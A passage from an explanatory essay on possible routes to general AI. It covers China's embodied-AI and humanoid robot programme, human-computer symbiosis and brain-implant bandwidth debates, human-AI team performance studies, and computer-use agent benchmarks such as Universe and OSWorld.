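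Zhu therefore wants AI based on "small data, big tasks", and thinks the usual approach has this backwards. In Yuan's interview, he says general AI must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. A chatbot does nothing until someone asks it a question, but the agent Zhu has in mind would notice a baby crying on the floor, work out what might be wrong, and decide that helping matters more than whatever it was doing.

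BIGAI's design has a separate part for each of these abilities. A "cognitive architecture" does the reasoning, one set of functions represents what the agent understands and can do, and another set represents what it values. The institute's first agent, Tong Tong, is a simulated girl of about three or four in a virtual world. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints a 2025 feature from *Science*, sponsored by BIGAI and Peking University, that calls Tong Tong the world's first AGI agent but gives no test results. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes evaluating such agents through physical and social interaction. The most useful comparison would be with a language model controlling the same simulated girl.

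Zhu's criticism that language models do small tasks is less convincing now that the same model can translate, write software and prove theorems. The point about motivation is stronger, since a language model usually acts on goals that people give it. But an agent could have its own goals without a physical body, as Tong Tong is supposed to. Zhu's argument is closer to Ma and Narayanan's case for motivation and interaction than to a case for robots.

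It also fits poorly with most of what China is building. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) explains that robots need vast amounts of interaction data, just as language models needed vast amounts of text. Training robots this way relies on the big-data method that Zhu rejects.

### Commercial and scientific motives

The programme has a well-documented commercial motive. China's workforce is shrinking, wages are rising, and the government wants to keep whole industrial supply chains inside the country. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in a report for the German think tank MERICS, list growth and economic and military power among the benefits that policymakers see in embodied AI. They list AGI last, with the word "possibly" in brackets. China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that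 in October 2026 the industry ministry official Wei Wei described the programme's broader goal in terms of practical applications and commercial growth.

Researchers, at least, also have a real scientific motive. Warehouse automation alone would be an unlikely reason to set up BIGAI. But the same people often have commercial motives too. Wang He, for example, also founded the robot company Galbot, and Tsinghua University's alumni have helped found 18 embodied AI companies. Researchers who need funding also have a reason to mention AGI, whatever their research is for.

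Most of the spending doesn't show whether the government wants AGI or only better factories, because it would pay for robots, data and technical standards in either case. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, but a robot replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year would have to cost no more than 160,000 to pay for itself in two years. Supporting the industry at a loss doesn't prove that the government is pursuing AGI, because China also supported its electric car makers before they became competitive, and AGI wasn't the goal there.

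Hannas and colleagues think the distinction matters less in China, where leading scientists believe that useful robots and AGI will come from the same work. They may be right about what the scientists believe, but they concede that it is hard to tell how much of the research will speed up AGI and how much will only make robots more useful.

### Data centres, simulators and robot makers

By the end of June 2026, China had opened more than 70 "training grounds" where people teach robots, and over 40 more were planned or under construction, according to Xinhua. One in Beijing's Shijingshan district covers 10,000 square metres and reproduces 16 working environments at full size (Beijing government, *China's Largest Humanoid Robot Training Center Opens in Beijing*, 2025). It has nearly 200 human trainers for 100 humanoids, and *Do Androids Dream of Domestic Feats?* (Hou, 2026) calls it a "school".

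Collecting demonstrations is slow. For *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, Chen, Baptista and Park (2026) visited a centre in Liuzhou where trainers wearing headsets steer humanoids through jobs such as packaging noodles and making coffee. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50. If each attempt takes a minute, the novice needs five hours to produce one usable example. The failed attempts may still be useful, since V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings that didn't indicate whether the robot had succeeded, but a model that simply copies its trainers can't do much with them.

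A smaller facility in Cixi has 40 robots and can produce over 30,000 hours of data a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026). If all 70 training grounds matched it, they would produce about 2.1 million hours a year, roughly four times the rate that Generalist AI reported in 2025. Even at that rate, it would take about 570 years to reach Goldberg's 1.2 billion hours.

Other groups use simulation. A centre in Shanghai has built a simulator called Ge Wu that can train 100 different kinds of robot with the same code. Galbot generates artificial examples of robot hands grasping objects, and Unitree, one of the largest humanoid makers, trains complex movements in simulation. Both companies use Nvidia's software for this, so the programme still depends on an American company.

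China has been much faster at making the robots themselves. It shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, which was 97% of the world total according to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026). The industry ministry expects production for the whole year to pass 100,000. These numbers include robots like Bumi, a 98-centimetre humanoid that dances and chats with children. The government's target for humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026 is much lower, at just over 10,000, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026).

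### Results in 2026

In June 2026, the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI announced that its model Spirit v1.6 was the first from China to lead RoboArena, an international ranking of general-purpose robot models. The model scored 1,924, ahead of two Nvidia models with 1,881 and 1,763 (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). RoboArena is unlikely to favour a Chinese rival to Nvidia, because Nvidia helped develop it.

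In RoboArena, evaluators at several universities give two unnamed models the same instruction on a real robot arm and judge which does better. The evaluators choose the tasks and surroundings, so models can't easily succeed by memorising. If the scores work like chess ratings, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead over its best competitor means it would win about 56% of direct comparisons, making it slightly better at handling objects. The ranking doesn't measure reasoning or any other ability that would make a robot model generally intelligent.

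Humanoids have improved unevenly. In August, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than the human world record. Yet MERICS reports that UBTech's founder said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, told an industry panel in March that much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working".

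Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI (Wenhui Bao, *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？*, 2026). A robot may do a job well where it trained but fail when the objects or the room change. Wang's admission is worth taking seriously because, although he has a commercial reason to praise Unitree's hardware, he has none to exaggerate how badly robots cope with new situations.

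### Whether more robots would help

In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots because more than 150 companies were making very similar ones (Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025)). Goldman Sachs had also warned that factories were expanding without orders, according to AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025). At a press conference in August 2026, the commission again warned against a herd-like rush and announced a national system for collecting data from real robots to ease the industry's shortage of data (Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026)).

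Wang Xingxing doubts that data is the main problem. At a conference in 2025, he argued that piling up data had worked for chatbots but not for robots, because the robots' models couldn't use it effectively (Global Neighbours' *Humanoid Robots Need a Job*). Goldberg told SiliconANGLE (2026) that collecting enough data would take a long time even with hundreds of people working by hand.

Robots that record data while doing real jobs could solve Goldberg's problem. If 100,000 humanoids each recorded eight hours a day for 300 days a year, they would collect 1.2 billion hours of data in five years. But a robot that can already sort parcels mostly records more parcel sorting, and a robot that can't do the job needs a person to steer it, which is the slow method again. The most useful recordings would come from robots that attempt unfamiliar tasks and can detect whether they succeeded, but few employers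 want such robots on a production line. Companies also use different hardware and software, so their data is hard to share.

Even a very large and varied collection of robot data might improve only robots. In experiments with PaLM-E and other robot models, training on robot data did not improve language models' general reasoning and often made it worse. Chinese developers would need to find something those experiments missed, perhaps an effect that appears only with far more data.

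### What would count as progress towards AGI

Production figures and profits can't show that the programme is working as a route to AGI, because a million warehouse robots could be profitable, and a major success for industrial policy, even if none of them could learn a second job.

A better early sign would be each new job taking less training than the last. A model that needed 1,000 hours of demonstrations for its first factory, 100 for its tenth and two for its hundredth would be learning something general about physical work. If the hundredth still took 1,000 hours, the model would only be accumulating separate skills. The training grounds could measure this now, because they already teach robots many different jobs.

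That would still be progress only in physical tasks. A laboratory could test whether robot data improves other abilities by running the two-copies experiment on a Chinese language model, training one copy on robot data and the other on an equal amount of new text or video. If the robot-trained copy did better at problems such as planning a project, and its lead grew with more robot data, the results would support CSET's description of the programme as a path to AGI.

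Demand for robot data might be a crude test of whether such data makes models more intelligent in general. If it did, companies that build chatbots would want to buy it even if they had no interest in robots. The Liuzhou centre hopes to sell its data to factories, but its staff told Reuters that prices are low and that the centre has no clear path to profit.

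## Joining people to computers, from Engelbart to brain implants

Robot makers in China and elsewhere are trying to give AI a body and experience of its own. An older proposal is to link a computer closely to a person, who already has both. If the two worked together well enough, the combined system might be more intelligent than any human, even if the computer alone were not intelligent at all.

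### Where Licklider's time went

When the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took up this idea, most people who needed a computer's help had to wait days for it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The computer would need only 47 seconds to calculate an answer, but it would not do so until the following week, long after the battle was over. Licklider wanted a computer that people could think with, as they do with a colleague.

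Part of the case for this came from Licklider's study of himself. In 1957, he kept track of what he did during working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

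If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the other 15% would still have taken as long, so Licklider could have worked at most about 6.7 times as fast (1 / 0.15). To speed him up further, the computer would have had to do some of the real thinking.

In Licklider's partnership between people and computers, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would calculate, plot graphs and test models. But he conceded that in the distant future machines alone would probably do most thinking better. The partnership was for the years in between, and he guessed that it might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) also highlights Licklider's point that augmentation may be only a stage on the way to full automation.

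### Tools that help to build better tools

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to redesign the whole way people work. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes four things that extend a person's natural abilities: physical tools, language, methods and training. Improving one tends to lead to improvements in the others. Engelbart's example is an architect who designs a building on a screen. The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect can change the design at once. To benefit, the architect needs the screen, a notation the computer can process and a new habit of testing ideas early.

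Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. It is fairly easy to tell whether a program works, so researchers could measure whether the tools were helping. The researchers were also programmers, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up their work on the next one. Engelbart later called this bootstrapping. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he presented bootstrapping in his 1968 demonstration as part of his team's approach, which was to use the system they were building for their own daily work.

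Suppose the first version takes 12 months to build and each version makes the team 20% faster. The second version then takes 10 months and the third a little over 8. If this continued indefinitely, the team could build any number of versions within six years. But if the tools only speed up the kind of work that filled 85% of Licklider's time, the team reaches the limit of 6.7 times its original speed after ten or eleven versions. Bootstrapping can keep accelerating only if the tools also get better at the part that people do.

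### Vinge's easier road

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and described four ways it might arrive. One was augmentation through a computer interface so intimate that its users would count as superhumanly intelligent. The others were AI in the usual sense, large computer networks, and biological improvements to the brain.

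Vinge thought improving people through networks and interfaces was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

This is a good argument for how to get a generally intelligent pair of person and computer, but the person is generally intelligent already. The difficult part is making the pair much better than the person alone. Vinge himself doubted that speed alone would do it. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A better interface might similarly let people finish the same thoughts sooner without enabling new kinds of thought.

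### How an implant moves a cursor

The most intimate interface so far is a brain-computer interface (BCI) with electrodes inside the brain. People who are paralysed can usually still try to move, and the neurons that would have directed the movement still fire. A cursor implant uses this roughly as follows:

1. Electrodes in the motor cortex, which directs movement, pick up the brief electrical spikes that nearby neurons produce when they fire.
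2. A computer counts the spikes from each electrode over intervals of a few hundredths of a second.
3. During calibration, the person watches a cursor travel to a target and tries to move a hand along with it. A program called a decoder learns how the counts change with the intended direction.
4. Afterwards the decoder estimates the intended movement from the counts and moves the cursor.
5. The person sees where the cursor went and corrects it.

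A very simple decoder adds up arrows, much as Brooks's robot did to avoid a chair:

cursor velocity = *k* Σ (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>) **d**<sub>i</sub>

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is how fast neuron *i* is firing, *b*<sub>i</sub> is its resting rate, **d**<sub>i</sub> is an arrow pointing in the direction for which it fires most, and *k* sets the cursor's speed. Suppose a neuron that prefers "right" rises from 10 spikes a second to 22, one that prefers "up" rises from 8 to 12, and one that prefers "left" falls from 15 to 9. The first contributes 12 to the right and the second 4 upwards. The third contributes −6 to the left, which is the same as 6 to the right. The cursor therefore moves 18 units right for every 4 up. Real decoders use many more neurons and usually learn more complicated rules.

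Speech implants work similarly, but the person tries to speak and the decoder estimates the sounds. A language model then helps choose the words, so when the signal is ambiguous, some of the accuracy comes from the model.

### Measuring the speed

Researchers measure cursor implants in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* describes a conservative version of this measure that penalises mistakes:

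rate = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / seconds

where *N* is the number of targets. With eight targets and one net correct selection per second, the rate is log<sub>2</sub> 7, or 2.8 bits per second. On the study's grid of 36 squares, someone who made 45 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute would score log<sub>2</sub> 35 × 42 / 60, or about 3.6.

In 2017, three people with academic implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink had reached 9.51 bits per second by July 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* In October 2026, SecurityLab reported a new Neuralink record of 11.32 bits per second and decoders that stay accurate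 for longer.

Text entry is usually measured in words per minute. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes an academic implant that decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. One participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. A participant in Neuralink's speech trial produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about 6% of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

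A score of 11.32 bits per second would be faster than ordinary mouse use, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts at 8 to 10. But *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a mouse at 4.8 to 6.4 on a different test, and scores from different tests can't be compared directly. The best implants now seem to give a paralysed person about as much control over a cursor as a working hand would.

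That is already very valuable. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys muscle control, who used a speech implant for two years without researchers present and works full time. The implant restores an ability that most people have, however, and Musk hopes for much more.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk argues that people will need to merge with AI to keep up with it, but that the connection between them is too slow. A computer can send and receive enormous amounts of data, while a person has to type or talk. In a 2024 interview (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he forecast that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Neuralink's record for cursor control rose by 19% from mid-2024 to October 2026, and a million bits per second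 would be nearly 90,000 times the current record.

Nick Bostrom had already criticised this route to superhuman intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brain surgery can cause infections and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the benefits by using a computer with their eyes and hands. The eye already sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Bostrom thought that delivering data faster would do little to speed up thought, because the slow part is understanding the data. Speeding up understanding would mean upgrading most of the brain. Anyone who could build such an upgrade would have built an AGI, and could run it on an ordinary computer without the surgery.

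The objection is strong against the idea that an implant would make people think faster. But Musk mostly complains about output, while Bostrom's figure for the eye concerns input. If people had far more thoughts than they could express, a faster way to express them would still help. Whether they do is partly an empirical question.

### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, think they do not. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, and their main example is typing. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. A word averages about 5 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, since a reader can often guess the next letter. So the rate is

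2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers could explain that result, so evidence from tasks with little movement matters more for implants. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the record holder took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Rates for other tasks in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

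Zheng and Meister call people's feeling that they have far more to express than they can "the Musk illusion". People could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they are thinking all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to about 6 bits per second by the typing method, before allowing for errors. The cursor record looks higher only because its test uses random targets. If someone used the cursor at 11.32 bits per second to pick letters from a keyboard with 31 keys, each selection would take log<sub>2</sub> 30, or 4.9 bits, so they could type 2.3 letters a second. This is about 28 words a minute, or only 2.3 bits per second of English.

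### Criticisms of the estimate

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. It corresponds to typing about 120 words a minute, which is exceptional. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51, or about 4 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's own table lists speech at 39 bits per second, a higher figure because that measurement judged how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, puts the limit at under 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A limit of 50 would still be 20,000 times lower than Musk's megabit per second.

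A more basic criticism is that the estimate ignores most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that it leaves out the fast, largely unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. Paradromics estimates the coordination of joints at 465 bits per second. An implant that controlled a robot arm or an artificial leg in detail might well need that much.

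In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains how both sides can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn, and Zheng and Meister count those decisions. Each turn also requires precise control of many muscles, but they don't count that control because a slightly different grip leads to the same result. Communication depends mainly on the decisions.

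Jiang also distinguishes between what an implant can record, what a computer can decode, and what the person means to express. For example, in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) report over 200 bits per second for a Paradromics implant, but their preclinical benchmark tests the device's capacity, not how fast a person can communicate with it. A better implant might also detect words that a person considered and rejected, so the person would still have to confirm which ones to send. Jiang considers it an open question whether people have a much faster inner stream of plans or meanings, but he expects the gains to diminish as implants improve.

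Bits per second are also a poor measure of how much a message achieves. The request "find a drug that blocks this protein" has 36 characters, so by Zheng and Meister's method it takes under four seconds to express, yet it could start weeks of work. The better an AI system is at filling in what the user left out, the less bandwidth the user needs to give it instructions. Checking the results is harder because a person can't read everything a fast system writes. Musk is right that this is a bottleneck, but a faster connection wouldn't remove it if the limit is how quickly people understand what they read.

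### An assistant that shares the wearer's body

Smart glasses offer a closer link without surgery. Researchers at Meta, which sells such glasses, argue in *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) that an assistant in the glasses is "embodied from the user's perspective". Its cameras and microphones pick up what the wearer sees and hears, and it helps the wearer act. It might coach someone through a recipe, or tutor them in mathematics without giving away the answers.

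They admit that current models are poor at this. Vision-language models still invent steps when planning physical tasks, and a model that can solve a maths problem may not be good at teaching someone else to solve it. They propose using world models similar to LeCun's.

Whether the assistant has a body is mostly a matter of definition. It can't reach for a pan, and if the wearer ignores its advice, it is much like the kitten that rode in the carousel. But it can suggest turning down the heat and then observe whether the sauce stops sticking. Like Ma and Narayanan's internet agent, it can act through a person and get evidence that it was wrong. It would still need some way to learn from this, because the right advice for one pan of sauce won't make a model more general if the model doesn't retain it.

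Licklider thought people and computers would perform better together. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) makes the stronger claim that intelligence emerges from their interaction, and proposes that researchers should study this interaction, rather than the individual model, as the main unit of intelligence. When a person and a drawing program take turns adding to a picture, each responds to what the other has just done, and the finished picture alone doesn't show how the ideas arose.

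Treating a person and a computer as one system is useful for studying collaboration, but it makes AGI harder to assess. A person with a pocket calculator would count as a generally intelligent system, but that doesn't mean calculators are close to AGI. To find out what the machine contributes, researchers have to compare the pair's performance with that of the person alone and the machine alone.

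### Whether people still improve the result

Chess has the longest record of such comparisons. Vinge had suggested letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, and in 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. At the time, people who directed chess programs well could clearly improve on the programs' play. Programs have since become so strong that in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use them, nearly every game is a draw.

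The broadest experimental evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Adding AI usually helped when the person was better, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise.

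A simple calculation shows why a helpful person can become a hindrance. Suppose someone checks an AI system's answers, corrects half of its mistakes, and wrongly overrules it on one in ten of its correct answers:

| AI alone | AI's mistakes corrected | Correct answers overruled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +20 | −6 | 74% |
| 90% | +5 | −9 | 86% |
| 98% | +1 | −10 | 89% |

The person's judgement is the same in every row. It stops helping once the AI is right more than about 83% of the time, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to spoil. In *Self++*, a framework for designing human-AI partnerships, Piumsomboon (2026) wants people always to be able to contest and override the AI. Good reasons for this include responsibility and the risk of relying on AI too much, but overriding the AI can reduce accuracy on tasks like these.

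Medical experiments fit this pattern. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a larger experiment with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35%, which was no better than people without them. Participants often left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion. The link between person and machine was the weak point, but an implant with more bandwidth would not have helped participants know which symptoms to mention.

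All these experiments used models that are now old. If the pattern has held, a person's corrections probably make the results worse on more tasks with newer models. People probably still improve the results when they know something the AI has no way to find out, such as where they feel pain or what they want done.

### What the machine gains

An implant's decoder learns how one person's neurons fire when that person tries to move or speak. This skill is narrow, and the decoder has to learn different signals when it is calibrated for someone else. The language model in a speech implant learned about words before it was added to the implant. None of the implant studies tested whether the software got better at other tasks, and there is little reason to expect that it would.

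Working with people could still teach a machine something general. Developers already train language models on people's preferences and use recordings from smart glasses to help train robots. The two-copies experiment could test this idea by training one copy on records of people correcting its work and the other on ordinary text.

Engelbart's bootstrapping is a more indirect route. Researchers with better tools can build better AI, and AI that writes programs is one such tool. Closer cooperation between people and computers would then bring AGI sooner, even if the machines learned nothing general from it.

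## The computer screen as a place to act and learn

Engelbart's group invented the mouse to help people work with computers more easily. Several AI developers have since proposed that machines should also learn to use the mouse, keyboard and screen. People file expenses, edit videos, design buildings and write software through this interface, so a machine that could do all the same things with it would come close to meeting Nilsson's standard for AGI, except in jobs that require manual work.

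The screen is also as convenient a place to practise as a simulation, because developers can run many copies at once and undo every mistake. The agent has no body in Ma and Narayanan's sense, but like the internet agent they imagine, it can act and observe the results. These advantages do not show that such practice leads to general intelligence, and the early attempts were discouraging.

### Universe

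OpenAI made the most ambitious version of the proposal in December 2016. *Universe* (2016) announced a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" on games, websites and other software. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so it could in principle operate any program without access to the program's code. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Clark (2016), who then worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI* that competition in AI was now over environments and computing power rather than fixed datasets.

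The interface worked well enough for an agent to learn through it. On a version of Pong that ran at four times the usual speed, OpenAI's starter agent learned within an hour to score 17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored only −11 because the ball was too fast for them. But this result doesn't show that the agent could learn anything other than Pong.

Rewards were a bigger problem. The release included 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 came with a reward, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. On websites, an agent that starts with no knowledge has to get its first reward by accident. If a booking takes five correct clicks in a row and each page has 20 things to click, random clicking would succeed about once in 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, attempts. OpenAI found that some browser tasks were hard to learn by exploring, but that agents could learn them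 by copying people.

*Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), which introduced a rival platform, pointed out that the remote desktop also lowered the frame rate and so made training longer.

OpenAI eventually replaced Universe with Gym Retro, which runs old console games directly and reads the score from the console's memory. This was much more practical, but it meant giving up the idea of one interface to every program.

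Gym Retro did allow a proper test of transfer. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and kept 11 for testing. An agent had a million steps, about 18 hours of play, to learn each test level. People practised on the other levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

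| Player | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|
| Standard learning algorithm (PPO), starting from nothing | 1,489 |
| Script that repeats successful button presses and ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| PPO after practice on the other 47 levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

Practice on other levels doubled the algorithm's score, so it had learned something it could reuse. Another algorithm, Rainbow, improved only from 2,749 to 2,969. The test levels also mostly contained the same objects in new arrangements, so they required much less transfer than using experience of Pong to learn a spreadsheet would.

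### World of Bits and ACT-1

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built *World of Bits*, a platform for web tasks, because they thought games lacked the variety of things people make for their own use. It grew out of Universe, and the agent again used low-level mouse and keyboard actions. An early version had 80 small web pages, with tasks ranging from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a recorded copy of a real site.

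Agents that copied people and then practised could complete a range of these tasks, but when Universe was released they were mostly still learning to use buttons, lists and sliders. Andrej Karpathy, who led this work at OpenAI, later called it "way too early" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that rewards were too rare for an agent to learn by pressing keys and clicking at random, and that it first needed the knowledge and internal representations that a language model gets from predicting text.

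In *ACT-1* (2022), the start-up Adept described general intelligence as the ability to "do anything a human can do in front of a computer", and proposed to reach it by training a model on every software tool that exists. Its model, also called ACT-1, was built on a large network of the kind used in language models. A Chrome extension gave the model a specially prepared version of the page, and the model chose which element to click or what to type. In the demonstrations, it carried out typed requests in a spreadsheet and in the sales program Salesforce, where one sentence could replace ten or more clicks.

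Adept claimed a route to general intelligence but published no success rates with the announcement. It sped up the videos because the model was slow, and the model did not yet work outside the browser. According to VIPS's *Adept ACT-1*, most of the team moved to Amazon in June 2024, and ACT-1 is no longer available. The demonstrations showed that a pretrained network could follow requests on a screen, but not how often it succeeded or whether learning one program made the next one easier to learn.

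### How an agent files an expense claim

Current computer-use agents are language models that also process images. At each step, the model receives the instruction, a record of what it has done and a new screenshot, and it outputs an action such as `click(300, 540)`, where the numbers are a position on the screen in pixels. Another program carries out the action. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, describe a task in which the agent has to claim travel expenses for an employee. It goes roughly like this:

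1. The company's guidelines are already open. The agent scrolls through them to find the right account codes and the documents it must upload.
2. It opens the expenses website and clicks on a field. If the click lands slightly to one side, the next screenshot shows that nothing has changed, and the agent can try again.
3. It searches the employee's email for receipts and tickets, and compares them with the charges on a bank's website.
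4. The form asks for personal details that the instruction didn't include. The agent has to realise that an earlier expense report contains them.
5. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. An agent that has finished with the inbox will probably miss this.
6. Two of the records disagree, and nothing on the computer can settle which is right. The agent should ask the employee, whom another language model plays.
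7. It uploads the documents, checks the form and submits the claim. A scoring program then inspects the result.

Very little of the difficulty comes from controlling the mouse. A person with perfect hand control could still do steps 4 to 6 badly, and the agents fail at much the same points. XLANG Lab's analysis found that the agents forget constraints, miss information that arrives late, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

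### OSWorld's scores

The best-known test of these agents is the original *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. After each task, a script checks the final state of the computer, for example whether the browser still holds Amazon's cookies. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by recognising that they are.

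At launch, the best agent, which used GPT-4 and read a text description of the screen, succeeded 12.24% of the time. The best agent that worked from screenshots alone managed 5.8%. Computer science students succeeded 72.36% of the time, taking a median of just under two minutes per task. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the test.

The students knew how to use computers but had not seen the tasks or the particular software before, so a model that outscores them isn't necessarily better than an experienced office worker. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. XLANG Lab, which helped create the original benchmark, now criticises it as too short and too narrow, because few tasks involve more than one or two programs.

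Tests of phone agents have followed the same course. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents can complete nearly all of the simpler tasks in AndroidWorld, and that a newer test uses longer tasks across several apps.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, including the expense claim, and they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. At its release in June 2026, the model that had scored 83.5% on the old test completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Length alone could account for a difference of this size. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, and each action has a 0.5% chance of being such a mistake, the chances of finishing are

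- 0.995<sup>30</sup> ≈ 86% for a task of 30 actions, the average in the old test
- 0.995<sup>318</sup> ≈ 20% for a task of 318 actions, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 in the new one

The match is partly luck, because agents can correct some mistakes and different models take different numbers of actions. Length is only part of the explanation. Even on new tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models XLANG Lab highlights, finished only 20% to 24%. The tasks are also harder per step, because more of them depend on information the agent hasn't been told.

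Scores rose quickly over the following months. OSWorld 2.0 reports both the share of tasks an agent finishes and a partial score for the checkpoints it passes, of which a task has 27 on average. The later Claude and Muse figures come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and the one for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
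| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (tasks that work offline) | no figure | 72.6% |

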